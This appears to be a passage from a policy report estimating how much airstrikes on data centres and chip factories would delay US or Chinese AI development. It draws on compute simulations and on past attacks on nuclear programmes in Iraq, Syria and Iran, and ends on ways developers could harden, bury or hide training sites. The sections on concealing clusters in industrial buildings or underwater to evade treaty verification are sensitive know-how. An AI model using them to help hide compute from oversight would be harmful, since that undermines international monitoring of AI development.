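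The effect of a single strike wears off as new chips arrive. If progress slowed exactly in proportion to the missing compute, the total delay from all the later shortfalls would be f × T / ln 2, where f is the fraction of compute lost and T is the time compute takes to double. A one-off loss of 90 per cent would then delay progress by 1.3T, or about 11 months with a doubling time of 8.7 months. Applying the sixfold slowdown in the same way gives about nine months. Both results are rough and assume that chip deliveries never slow down.

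### A simulation of strikes on the United States and China

A July 2026 simulation combines these factors for the two leading AI powers. It sets a target level of effective compute for a given capability, such as superintelligence or an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. It then calculates the delay as the difference between when each country would reach that target with an attack and without one.

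The modeller took the growth of the world's compute from an existing forecast, and the distribution of chips within each country from Epoch AI's data on large clusters. Separate estimates of chip supply and demand put China's share of the world's compute at about 14 per cent. The modeller lowered this to 9 per cent by the date of the attack, expecting the United States to have partly closed off legal imports, smuggling and the remote use of foreign chips by then. As in the AI Futures Model, algorithmic progress depends on compute, so an attack on chips slows that progress too.

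The smallest attack in the simulation hits only the largest data centres and destroys 50 to 90 per cent of the country's compute at the time. It barely changes the date of superintelligence, because world chip production keeps rising and chips keep getting faster, so every year adds more compute than the year before.

The greatest delay from an attack on chip production alone is almost ten times as long as that from an attack on data centres alone. The modeller thinks losing the few factories that make and package leading chips would probably remove more than 90 per cent of future compute for years, even if the makers of memory and manufacturing equipment were unharmed. In a narrower version of this attack, the attacker hits only the leading chipmakers in Taiwan and China.

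But an attack on chip production has to come early. By the time AI systems show alarming abilities, developers will already own most of the chips they need to finish development. Attacking production would then bring almost no benefit, and the attacker would have to target data centres instead.

Destroying existing chips and also cutting off future deliveries adds little to the maximum delay, but it means a later strike is still useful. A country that has lost most of its chips depends more on future deliveries, so cutting them off still hurts it at a late date.

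In the most severe scenario, the attacker destroys 90 per cent of the country's compute and then, every month and with no end date, 90 per cent of whatever new compute has come online. The factories are damaged too, so few new chips get made. This scenario has by far the largest effect. Extra compute brings diminishing returns, so losing its last chips sets back a developer's research far more than losing its first.

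Such a campaign would be a long war rather than a single airstrike. Even the one-off versions involve several dozen sites, by the modeller's conservative estimate, and each site can contain several buildings that the attacker would have to destroy separately.

China would have to destroy more sites than the United States would, and at a greater distance from home. It also relies on American-designed chips, so an attack on American supplies would damage its own. The modeller considers a Chinese first strike almost infeasible.

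### How far a government could offset the loss by pooling

Pooling means a government takes the country's surviving compute and gives it to one leading project. In the simulation, the project receives nine-tenths of what survives and of everything the country installs later. It stops serving customers, which the modeller had assumed would take up 37 per cent of a leading developer's compute, and uses all its compute for research and training.

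If the government pools compute in the leading project in the same month as a combined attack on data centres and chip production, it almost cancels the delay. After an attack on chip production alone, pooling can leave the leading project with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. A country that blockaded Taiwan to slow American AI might frighten the US government into pooling compute, which would speed up the leading American project.

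Pooling compute can have a large effect. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which dates from before 2026, puts China's share of world compute at roughly 15 per cent and that of DeepSeek, one of its best-known developers, at barely 1 per cent. If a strike destroyed 90 per cent of China's chips, the country would have 1.5 per cent of the old world total left. If the government then gave nine-tenths of that to the national project, the project would have 1.35 per cent, more than DeepSeek had before the attack.

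American compute is more concentrated to begin with. AI Futures Project put the leading American company's share at 10 to 15 per cent of the world total. On the Carnegie figures, the United States holds almost three-quarters of the world's capacity, so losing 90 per cent of it and pooling the rest would leave one project with about 7 per cent of the world total. On the simulation's assumption, the leading company had used only 63 per cent of its share for research, or between 6 and 9 per cent of the world total. If all the pooled compute went to research, the project would have about as much as the company's research had before, or up to a third less.

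These calculations are based on all chips being interchangeable. In practice, the government would have to collect many types of chip, in many places, from owners with existing contracts, and customers such as hospitals and banks would lose access to the chips they had been renting. Software written for one type of chip may run badly on another, and connecting distant sites for a single training run is also difficult (see the section on relocation). A transfer completed within a month is therefore close to the best case for the defender.

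A government can also pool its compute only once. If both governments already believe they are racing for superintelligence, they may have pooled their compute before any attack, and the strike would then hit a project with no reserve. In the simulation, any pooling happens in response to the strike. For a government that had pooled earlier, the simulated delays without pooling are the better guide, although its project would also have been further along when the attack came.

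### Why the estimates range from six months to more than seven years

The figures from the simulation and from the slowdown analysis look contradictory side by side:

| Situation | What happens to compute | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, overall summary | Varies with the scale of the attack | Roughly 1 to 5 years of delay |
| Simulation, attack in the last year before superintelligence | Any of the attacks considered | No more than 3 years |
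| Simulation, early attack on the leading developer and on chip production | The developer's present and future compute falls by 90% | About 7.5 years |
| The same attack just as training would have finished | The same | About 6 months |
| Slowdown analysis | Falls to a tenth and stays constant | Each stage takes about 6 times as long |

The 7.5-year and six-month figures come from an online comment in which the modeller compared the simulation with the slowdown analysis. They fall outside the summary range of 1 to 5 years because they describe an unusually severe cut in computing power, made at the most and least favourable times. The range is a rule of thumb for extensive attacks, and a strike on data centres alone can delay development by less than a year.

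Most of the remaining difference between the two figures comes from how close the developer was to superintelligence when its compute was cut. A sixfold slowdown adds five months for each month of work that remained. A developer that was 18 months away at constant compute would now need nine years, a loss of seven and a half. One that was five weeks away would lose about six months. These calculations assume that compute never recovers, so they don't reconstruct the simulation, but they show how the same cut can produce both figures.

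With one year of work left, the same rule gives a loss of five years, more than the simulation's limit of three. The simulated developer loses less time because it still gets some new chips in most scenarios, and each new chip makes a bigger difference when the developer has so few.

The 29-month hardware lag from a 90 per cent cut does not obviously explain a 7.5-year delay. In principle, a developer whose compute follows the old curve 29 months late should reach each capability no more than 29 months late, since it starts with the algorithms it already had. But the 7.5-year scenario also includes an attack on chip production. If the cut and the attack each removed 90 per cent of future chips, only 1 per cent of planned deliveries would remain, and the hardware lag would climb towards 6.6T, or almost five years. Slower growth in compute could account for the other two and a half years, and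 the modeller does expect power supplies and chip production to slow the build-up eventually.

The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a simpler rule, equating a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of about one to two years. The rule compares two countries that both keep adding compute, so it is closest to a case in which deliveries also fall by 90 per cent. Algorithms spreading from the leader to the laggard would explain why this lead is somewhat shorter than the 29-month hardware lag.

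All of these numbers are too high for the loss of one large training site. In the earlier example of a country with 20 equal sites, four of them owned by the leading developer, losing one site sets national compute back by about three weeks and the developer's own compute back by three and a half months. Repairs, the search for a free cluster and the age of the last backup would then matter more than anything in the simulation.

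### Whether the defender keeps buying chips

The simulation assumes a defender with the will and money to continue. The modeller acknowledges that an attack would frighten private investors and insurers away from data centres, and leaves open whether the government would pay instead. If construction stopped for a year and then resumed at the old rate of growth, every later milestone that depends on compute would slip by up to a year, in addition to the time lost from the strike itself.

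A government would have good reasons to support the industry after an attack. When rivals attack a country over a technology, that is strong evidence that they consider it decisive. According to Astral Codex Ten, American companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres before any were bombed, so the state would be supporting an existing industry rather than creating one. The Gulf projects that went ahead during the war with Iran are further evidence, although their owners faced attacks on a few cloud facilities, not a campaign against AI.

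The owner of a damaged site can replace lost chips only if manufacturers are still making them, however much money it has. Chip deliveries would probably continue after a limited strike on a small power, though Epoch AI thought that even the closure of the Strait of Hormuz could slow the expansion of data centres. If a strike led to war around Taiwan, deliveries might stop for both sides, and the delay might not improve the attacker's position in the race.

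Replacing lost computing power also depends on having somewhere to put the new chips. Developers usually order chips for buildings under construction, and an attacker that hits only finished sites leaves those orders and buildings untouched. If the attacker also destroys the buildings under construction, the chips can arrive on time and sit in a warehouse for months.

### Whether software could race ahead on the surviving chips

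A strike causes little delay if AI systems are already doing most AI research. They could improve their own algorithms, and the better algorithms would make them better researchers, a feedback loop that some writers call a software intelligence explosion. The surviving chips might be enough to sustain it.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the main objection, which is that even if AI researchers produce ideas very quickly, they may still need large experiments to find out which ones work, so progress would stall without more hardware. Forethought calls the paper a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

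In its other paper, Forethought estimates a 60 per cent chance that software progress would keep accelerating, at least at first, after the initial boost from automation. The estimate depends on r, which measures how much algorithms improve when research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. Forethought's range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which is close to that threshold.

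Forethought also guesses that algorithms could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient after automation before they reach a limit. Losing 90 per cent of its chips would leave a developer with about a tenth of its computing power. If Forethought's range is anywhere near right, better software could more than make up for that loss, and the only question would be how fast.

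*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by contrast, uses a model in which algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Cutting off a developer's chips would then slow its algorithmic progress too. The evidence for this comes from years when humans did the research, so it is weaker if AI systems take over that work. The case for a software explosion is also uncertain, because nobody has yet seen one and the estimates of r rest on historical data and judgement.

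Bombing would be pointless if an intelligence explosion finished before the attack. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* discusses a proposed agreement under which the United States would put its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's if the other broke the deal. Forethought argues that if detection took several days, the explosion might already be over. The cheating state might also copy out the weights and algorithms just before it lost the data centres. A state without such an agreement would need longer to notice, decide and attack.

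### The problem of striking early enough

An early attack delays development the most, because developers own fewer chips, most of the compute they will need has yet to be manufactured, and they are still far from superintelligence. But the case for attacking is also weakest then. A leader would have to risk a great-power war based on a forecast, because no one can show that the rival's project will succeed or that its product will be dangerous.

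In Gan's model, little time may be left to act once the evidence is clear. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. The first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half only three, because more capable models speed up research. An attacker that waited for the halfway point would have three months to gather intelligence, decide and strike. If the strike caused a lasting tenfold cut in computing power, progress would slow sixfold and those three months would become 18. The full-speed figure of 18 months comes from a scenario, not measurement, but in any model where AI speeds up AI research, the second half of the progress will take less time than the first.

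Waiting also makes the attack larger. As developers install more chips at more sites, the attacker has to destroy more of them to remove the same share. A single well-timed strike near the end is unlikely to be enough, because late strikes have to hit the most targets and delay development by the fewest months.

The effect of a strike also depends on whether the target is ahead or behind. A trailing developer can learn from the leader through published papers, departing staff, theft or study of the leader's products. In Gan's calibration, a follower six months behind gets 81 per cent of its initial progress this way and 19 per cent from its own research. If a strike cut the follower's compute tenfold, its own research would slow by a factor of 3.2, but its total progress would at first fall by only about 13 per cent. The 81 per cent is derived from the scenario, not observed, and the model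 assumes that the follower can absorb other people's methods without using any compute, which is surely too optimistic. Still, the result suggests that an American strike on a trailing Chinese project would delay it less than the loss of hardware implies, unless the United States also stopped its own discoveries from leaking.

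## What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

The delays calculated so far come from models. The closest historical cases are the few attacks on nuclear programmes in which one state destroyed another's equipment to delay a weapon. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, counts only three that were not part of a wider bombing campaign. The Allies attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Since then, Israel and the United States have bombed Iran's nuclear sites, first in June 2025 and again in the war that began in February 2026.

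A state can make the explosive core of a nuclear bomb by running a reactor and extracting plutonium from the used fuel, or by enriching uranium, which means spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges until it contains enough of the rare isotope uranium-235. A reactor is a conspicuous building that takes years to construct, while centrifuges are small machines that fit in a hall or a tunnel.

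### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it had started up. *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a CIA assessment, called the attack a significant setback but judged that it had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions. The State Department's intelligence branch had reached a similar view ten weeks after the raid, calling the setback temporary and warning that Iraq might now want a bomb more, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021).

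Many politicians later credited the Osiraq raid with stopping an Iraqi bomb. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, a 2005 article by Reiter, collects the main claims for this view and disputes it. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argued more cautiously that the raid only had to delay Iraq until the Gulf War of 1991, because sanctions and inspections then ended the programme.

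The first dispute is over how much plutonium the reactor could have made, and the estimates Reiter gathers differ widely. The last column, calculated for this report, assumes 5 kilograms per bomb, which is what the most advanced designs need. Iraq's engineers would probably have needed more.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq, in late 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
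| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | 2.4 months |

The Congressional Research Service was more sceptical than any of these. It thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to build one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

Reiter argues that Iraq could not have evaded the safeguards at the Osirak reactor. French technicians worked there all the time and filed daily reports. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. They would also have used much more fuel than normal research required, and France supplied the fuel. France was also planning to switch to a fuel that was far less useful for weapons.

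Critics of the inspections replied that Iraq had already kept inspectors out for a few months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout and that inspectors later accounted for all the fuel. His argument is persuasive about secret diversion of fuel, but it depends on whether French governments would have kept putting non-proliferation ahead of a valuable customer for a decade or more.

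The second point in dispute is what Iraq did next. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, found that the raid triggered a new, covert weapons programme but forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. In an earlier article, quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike* (2011), she wrote that before June 1981 Iraq had no organisation, staff or funding dedicated to acquiring a bomb. By September it had all three and a clear mandate from Saddam Hussein. That month Saddam brought back the country's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979.

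According to Reiter, the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the attack to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards. His sources are Jafar and another Iraqi physicist, Khidhir Hamza. Hamza's reliability is in doubt, because a former co-author concluded that he had exaggerated his experiences and Saddam's son-in-law called him a professional liar. The later figures are also undated, so they may include growth that Iraq's eight-year war with Iran would have caused even without the Israeli raid.

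Iraq's interest in a bomb predates the raid. The Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*, based on declassified documents, dates critical progress in the nuclear programme to around 1979, and Reiter reports that in December of that year Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon. This doesn't necessarily contradict Braut-Hegghammer, because a ruler can give such an order long before anyone sets up an organisation to carry it out. Her 2011 article, as quoted by USC Dornsife, described the early effort as "directionless and disorganized".

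After the raid, Iraq turned to enrichment. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes the Duelfer Report, the American inquiry into Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, which says Iraq was forced to make this change because it had lost the reactor and failed to replace it. In 1985, after France declined to rebuild the reactor, Iraq also began a secret project to build its own. This never got beyond theoretical studies, and Iraq essentially abandoned it in 1988, reportedly because it competed with enrichment for resources. By August 1990, Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected enough material for one bomb by 1993 or 1994, while David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated two bombs by 1995 and three a year from 1997.

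These dates imply that Iraq needed 12 to 14 years after the raid to produce material for a first bomb. Barak's 15 years is therefore a fair estimate of how far Iraq was from a bomb after the attack. It measures delay only if the reactor would otherwise have produced a bomb almost at once, which is contrary to most of the estimates in the table. Tamsett argues that the long and difficult enrichment effort was itself the delay. Reiter argues that the reactor was a dead end that the French could have closed at any time, so the raid pushed Iraq from a monitored route to an unmonitored one. He adds that Iraq had not solved the problems of bomb design by 1991 and would have faced them whichever material it used.

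Reiter's view of the reactor is the more convincing one, but the claim that the raid brought an Iraqi bomb closer is less certain. It depends on how soon Saddam would have started a secret programme anyway, once he found that the French reactor was no use to him. *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don’t have to* (Carpenter and Grufman, 2011), a digest of new research, reports that Braut-Hegghammer thinks both camps' accounts are incomplete and that the Iraqi case should not be used to predict the outcome elsewhere.

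### Syria, 2007

Israel's second attack on a reactor was much more successful than its first. On 6 September 2007, its aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert. American intelligence officials later said the building had held a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help and suited to making plutonium. Syria denied this, cleared the wreckage within weeks and built another building there. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, concluded in 2011 that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor.

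Syria is not known to have restarted its nuclear project after Israel's raid. The project depended on one building and on foreign designers, and Syria had no nuclear industry that could replace them. Israel stayed silent about the raid until 2018, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate.

No one can say how long the strike on al-Kibar would have delayed Syria in normal circumstances. Civil war broke out in 2011 and the Islamic State group later captured the area, so Syria could hardly have completed a reactor there anyway. Even so, al-Kibar is the strongest case for preventive bombing. Israel destroyed the country's only plant of its kind in a single night without starting a war, and Syria did not visibly revive the programme.

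### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran's programme was far more advanced. Iran had mastered enrichment and could make its own centrifuges. Its main enrichment plants were at Natanz and at Fordow, inside a mountain, and it had a large nuclear complex at Isfahan. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed all three sites on 22 June. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant that inspectors knew well, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026).

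Officials disagreed within days about how much time this had cost Iran:

| Who | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked first assessment | June 2025 | A few months |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | June 2025 | Some enrichment possible again within months |
| John Ratcliffe, director of the CIA | June 2025 | Years to rebuild several key facilities |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | June 2025 | Many years |
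| Pentagon spokesman | July 2025 | One to two years |

President Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Some of the disagreement is political, and the leaked assessment was written in a hurry by analysts who had low confidence in it. But the estimates also differ because Ratcliffe was speaking of rebuilding large plants, which takes years, while Grossi meant getting a few groups of centrifuges running, which might be all Iran needs to finish a bomb's worth of material.

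A small plant could be enough because Iran had already done most of the enrichment. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an IAEA figure of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further. Weapons-grade uranium is around 90 per cent, but by the standard formula, material at 60 per cent has already had about 99 per cent of the separation work it needs. Most of that work goes into the early stages, when the uranium-235 is still very dilute.

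Iran's uranium stock probably survived. Ynet cites an assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security, Albright's research group, that 265 to 287 kilograms may be buried at Isfahan and as much as 80 at Fordow, with the rest, at least 73 to 95 kilograms, at Natanz. The uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so Iran could move it without heavy transport if it can get into the tunnels. American intelligence agencies reportedly think Iran can reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening, although the site is under constant surveillance.

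Iran had also begun to spread out and dig deeper before the strikes. On 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing started, it declared a new underground enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit the next day, and in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was. Iran has also been tunnelling under Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, in a project it announced after suspected sabotage wrecked a centrifuge workshop in 2020. A new report on the mountain caused alarm in September 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026), and Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike the site.

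Iran began digging years before the 2025 bombing, and Fordow dates from the 2000s. Smaller attacks and the fear of bombing very probably prompted the digging. Reiter noted in 2005 that Iraq, North Korea and Iran had all tried to scatter and hide their facilities after the Osirak raid, so one raid made later raids on other countries harder.

The June 2025 estimates can no longer be checked against events, because the attackers struck again eight months later. NDTV Profit's *Hormuz, Missiles, Cyberattacks* dates the start of the new campaign to 28 February 2026. Trump listed the nuclear programme among his reasons for it, which suggests he did not think the first strikes had settled the matter.

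By August, according to Ynet, officials and nuclear experts were saying that the strikes had slowed the programme significantly but not eliminated it. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations told The New York Times that the capability was "largely still there". Both assessments can be true if the first refers to the plants and the second to the uranium, the trained engineers and the ability to make centrifuges.

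Three months later, it was still uncertain where the uranium was. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that in November the IAEA, which had had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025, could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it. An attacker in this position doesn't know how much time it has gained, and may feel it has to strike again to be sure.

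The strikes have not made Iran agree to terms either. In July, American analysts expected that continued bombing would not soften its negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). Al-Monitor suggested in September that Iran's case for building a weapon might be growing. That is a judgement about motives, and no public evidence shows that Iran's leaders have decided to build one.

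### What the cases have in common

Single cases can't settle whether bombing works, so some scholars have studied the cases together. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines how bombing nuclear facilities affects proliferation in general, not only in the case of Osirak. In a related statistical study, they collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state had attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do either if the two countries had fought before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if their foreign-policy interests were far apart.

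The effect of bombing is hard to isolate because states in violent rivalries are more likely to be attacked, but also have strong reasons to seek nuclear weapons whether or not anyone bombs them. If such a state intensifies its programme after a raid, the raid may not be the reason. The sample is also very small. Fuhrmann describes attacks as relatively rare in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a survey of cases in which states bombed or considered bombing nuclear facilities.

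Reiter, quoted on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, concludes from the wider record that preventive strikes "generally fail". The strike on Al-Kibar in Syria is difficult to reconcile with that conclusion. Braut-Hegghammer hypothesises in a policy brief that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target is, which is consistent with both Syria and Iran.

After an attack, a country at an early stage has the most trouble rebuilding, may not find a supplier willing to help, and may decide that the weapon isn't worth pursuing. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and its officials and scientists have careers tied to the programme. If its leadership is divided, an attack may persuade it to go ahead. Attacks on countries between these two stages have mixed results. She wrote this 14 years before the bombing of Iran and named Iran as a country that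 an attack might push towards a weapon.

If the same holds for AI, strikes would work best against the countries that matter least to its development. A state with one large training site, imported chips and foreign engineers resembles Syria in 2007. The United States and China are closer to the advanced nuclear programmes because both have many sites, thousands of experienced researchers and several competing developers, although China still depends partly on foreign chips.

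### Where AI programmes would recover faster

Iraq could not reorder the reactor it lost, but AI chips are mass-produced, so a developer that loses them can order more. While it waits, the government can redirect chips that other companies in the country already own. Chips also earn money, which gives a company a commercial reason to rebuild a data centre even if its government has no interest in superintelligence, whereas Saddam had to pay for his programme out of a wartime budget.

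Iran's stock of 60 per cent uranium resembles the saved weights of an interrupted training run, because both store nearly all the work done so far in a form that is easy to move. But the uranium cannot be copied. If attackers bury it under a collapsed tunnel, Iran has to dig it out, and if they destroy it, Iran has to start again. A developer can keep copies of the weights in ten places and lose no work if nine are destroyed.

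The effect of losing chips also fades faster than the effect of losing a reactor. A bomb needs a roughly fixed amount of material, so a reactor destroyed in 1981 was still a loss in 1990. A country that loses chips makes up most of the loss within about two years if deliveries continue at the rate assumed in the previous section, and better algorithms meanwhile reduce the number of chips it needs.

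Iran's missiles may show better than its reactors how well strikes work against things a country owns in large numbers. Yeni Safak's *Iran retains an estimated 1,500-2,500 missiles, WSJ reports* relays an American intelligence estimate from November 2026, after months of strikes on missile sites and factories. A former Pentagon official said that even 1,500 missiles would mean Iran had restored more than half of its pre-war arsenal. The agencies have low confidence in the estimate. The comparison with training chips is also imperfect, because missiles are easier to scatter and Iran makes its own.

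### Where AI programmes would be easier to stop

Training sites need far more power than centrifuge plants. Enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, and modern centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours per unit. A plant that did this work over a year would draw an average of under 30 kilowatts. Even a plant ten times less efficient would draw less than 300 kilowatts, about as much as three racks of AI chips. A large training site draws hundreds of megawatts, at least several hundred times more, so it needs power lines, substations and cooling equipment that are difficult to bury and easy to damage.

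AI developers also have fewer suppliers. After 1981, Iraq bought centrifuge technology from West Germany and specialised instruments from Japan, and got uranium ore from Brazil, Portugal, Niger and its own mines. When one seller refused, Iraq could often find another. A developer that loses access to leading chips has almost no other source, because TSMC makes nearly all of them.

The Iraqi case suggests that dependence on foreign suppliers can matter more than the bombing. Iraq turned to enrichment because it could not replace its lost reactor without France. If France had rebuilt it, the raid would have delayed Iraq by a few years. Likewise, a strike on a country that imports its chips would do lasting harm mainly if the suppliers then refused to sell more. But suppliers can refuse without a strike, and American export controls already block some sales.

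### Whether a strike would increase the effort

The Iraqi programme's staff grew more than 17-fold after the raid and its budget grew 25-fold, according to Reiter's figures. The leading AI developers could not expand that much, because they already spend as much as investors, power supplies and chip production allow. A government could still pool their compute and order their researchers onto one project.

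China may be closer to Iraq's position than its size suggests. Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had a nuclear research establishment but only a vague ambition to build a weapon until the raid prompted its leaders to commit to one. If Stokes is right that AGI is not yet the guiding goal of China's AI community, a strike could prompt Beijing to start the national superintelligence project that the strike was meant to prevent, with far more money, engineers and industry than Iraq had.

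None of the countries bombed in these cases had nuclear weapons, and none could do comparable damage to its attacker's own nuclear programme. Iran has done the most harm in return, by closing the Strait of Hormuz and hitting American forces and data centres in the Gulf. Strikes between the United States and China would be different, because both have nuclear weapons and could retaliate in kind. According to the Belfer Center brief, Washington considered attacking China's nuclear programme during the Cold War. It decided not to, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

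## How developers could relocate, harden or hide training

A developer that fears a strike can protect its chips, spread them out, move them abroad or hide them. Some of these measures conflict. Air defences and tunnels draw attention to a site, but without them a warehouse that nobody suspects would burn as easily as Amazon's buildings did in the Gulf.

The judgements in this table are rough and treat each option on its own, although a state could combine several.

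| Option | Scale that looks feasible today | Main cost | Protection against attack | Protection against discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence and hardening | Any, including gigawatt campuses | Interceptors, stronger buildings | Partial | None |
| Underground site | Ordinary data centres; larger ones under consideration | Building time, power and cooling | Good against drones, weaker against heavy bombs | Little, unless the digging also stays secret |
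| Ordinary industrial building | About 100,000 chips | Lost scale | None once a rival finds it | Some |
| Underwater site | A few megawatts; more in theory | Maintenance | Some, but sabotage is easy | Some, once built |
| Several linked sites | Several gigawatts on paper | Fibre and engineering | Good against a single strike | None for large sites |
| Foreign or rented site | Up to a gigawatt or more | Dependence on the host | Depends on the host | Little |

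### Defending a site where it stands

Data centres are large and fixed, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told EnterpriseAM that they are "soft targets" that anyone can see on Google Maps. Nets and electronic jamming offer cheap protection against drones, while systems that shoot down drones and missiles cost far more. Owners can also store spare parts nearby to shorten repairs. These measures make a site less profitable, but they don't slow training or limit the number of chips.

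Before the war with Iran, data center owners mostly prepared for car bombs, smuggled explosives and intruders. A security consultant quoted in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) said that protection against missiles "has not been the top priority".

The economics favour the attacker. According to Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), the head of the American power company Constellation asked who would insure a $20 billion facility in the Middle East against a $5,000 drone. One small drone is unlikely to destroy a site of that size, but it may be able to disable it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that damage to the cooling, transformers or generators can shut down a large cluster. It also warns that even air defences and reinforced buildings may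 not withstand a long campaign by cheap drones or an attack on the outside power supply.

Distance protects some countries more than any of these measures. Vogt and Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute, expect most American and Chinese data centres to stay in their home countries, out of reach of all but the most aggressive attacks. But a strike by either country on the other would be such an attack, and both know roughly where the other's biggest sites are.

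### Building underground

Larry Hall, who sells converted bunkers in Kansas, told Jones that an underground, nuclear-hardened data centre costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, about twice as much as one above ground. A shelter the size of a Manhattan city block might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers. Hall has an interest in the business, and most of his clients want something smaller.

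If his price held for larger sites, the shelter would be cheap compared with its contents. If a 200-megawatt site needed 500,000 square feet, going underground would add about $500 million. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, puts the cost of AI capacity at $50 billion or more per gigawatt including chips, so the whole site would cost at least $10 billion and the shelter would add no more than about 5 per cent. Power and cooling equipment would raise the extra cost, because almost all the electricity used in the tunnels becomes heat that has to be removed.

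The delay from building underground may matter more than the added cost. Hall expects an underground site to take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. If the difference were 18 months, the world's compute would double about twice during the delay at the growth rate used earlier. A developer could use surface sites in the meantime to avoid falling behind, but those would remain exposed to strikes. Underground sites are also harder to maintain and expand.

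Underground data centres already exist in disused mines, Cold War bunkers and caves in the United States, China and Europe, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). None is publicly known to hold a leading training cluster. Rock would stop the kind of drones that hit Amazon, but American bombs reached Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain. An attacker that could not reach the chips could still strike the power lines, cooling plant and entrances. Building underground might also fail to keep the site secret. Fordow was already publicly known when it was bombed, and a large tunnelling project would itself arouse suspicion.

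### Ordinary industrial buildings

An existing industrial building can hold 100,000 AI chips, as xAI showed when it converted a factory in Memphis. That project was public, but a hidden version would need the same amount of power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a MIRI report, estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Analysts use the H100, an Nvidia chip, as a unit of computing capacity, so a newer chip that is twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

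Very few buildings use that much electricity. The same report cites a 2023 estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts. The main limit on a hidden site is therefore power, not floor space. But new chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as those of the year before, so a site with a fixed power supply could offer about four times as much compute after three years if its owner kept replacing the chips.

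According to the underwater study discussed next, industrial buildings are probably the easiest way to hide a medium-sized cluster because they need little unusual construction. They have no physical protection, so a rival that found the site could destroy all of it in one night. Air defences would make the building safer but would also reveal it.

### Under the sea

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could evade an international limit by training a leading model on the seabed. It concludes that a run on 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible, but only for a rich state that cares more about concealment than about cost or speed.

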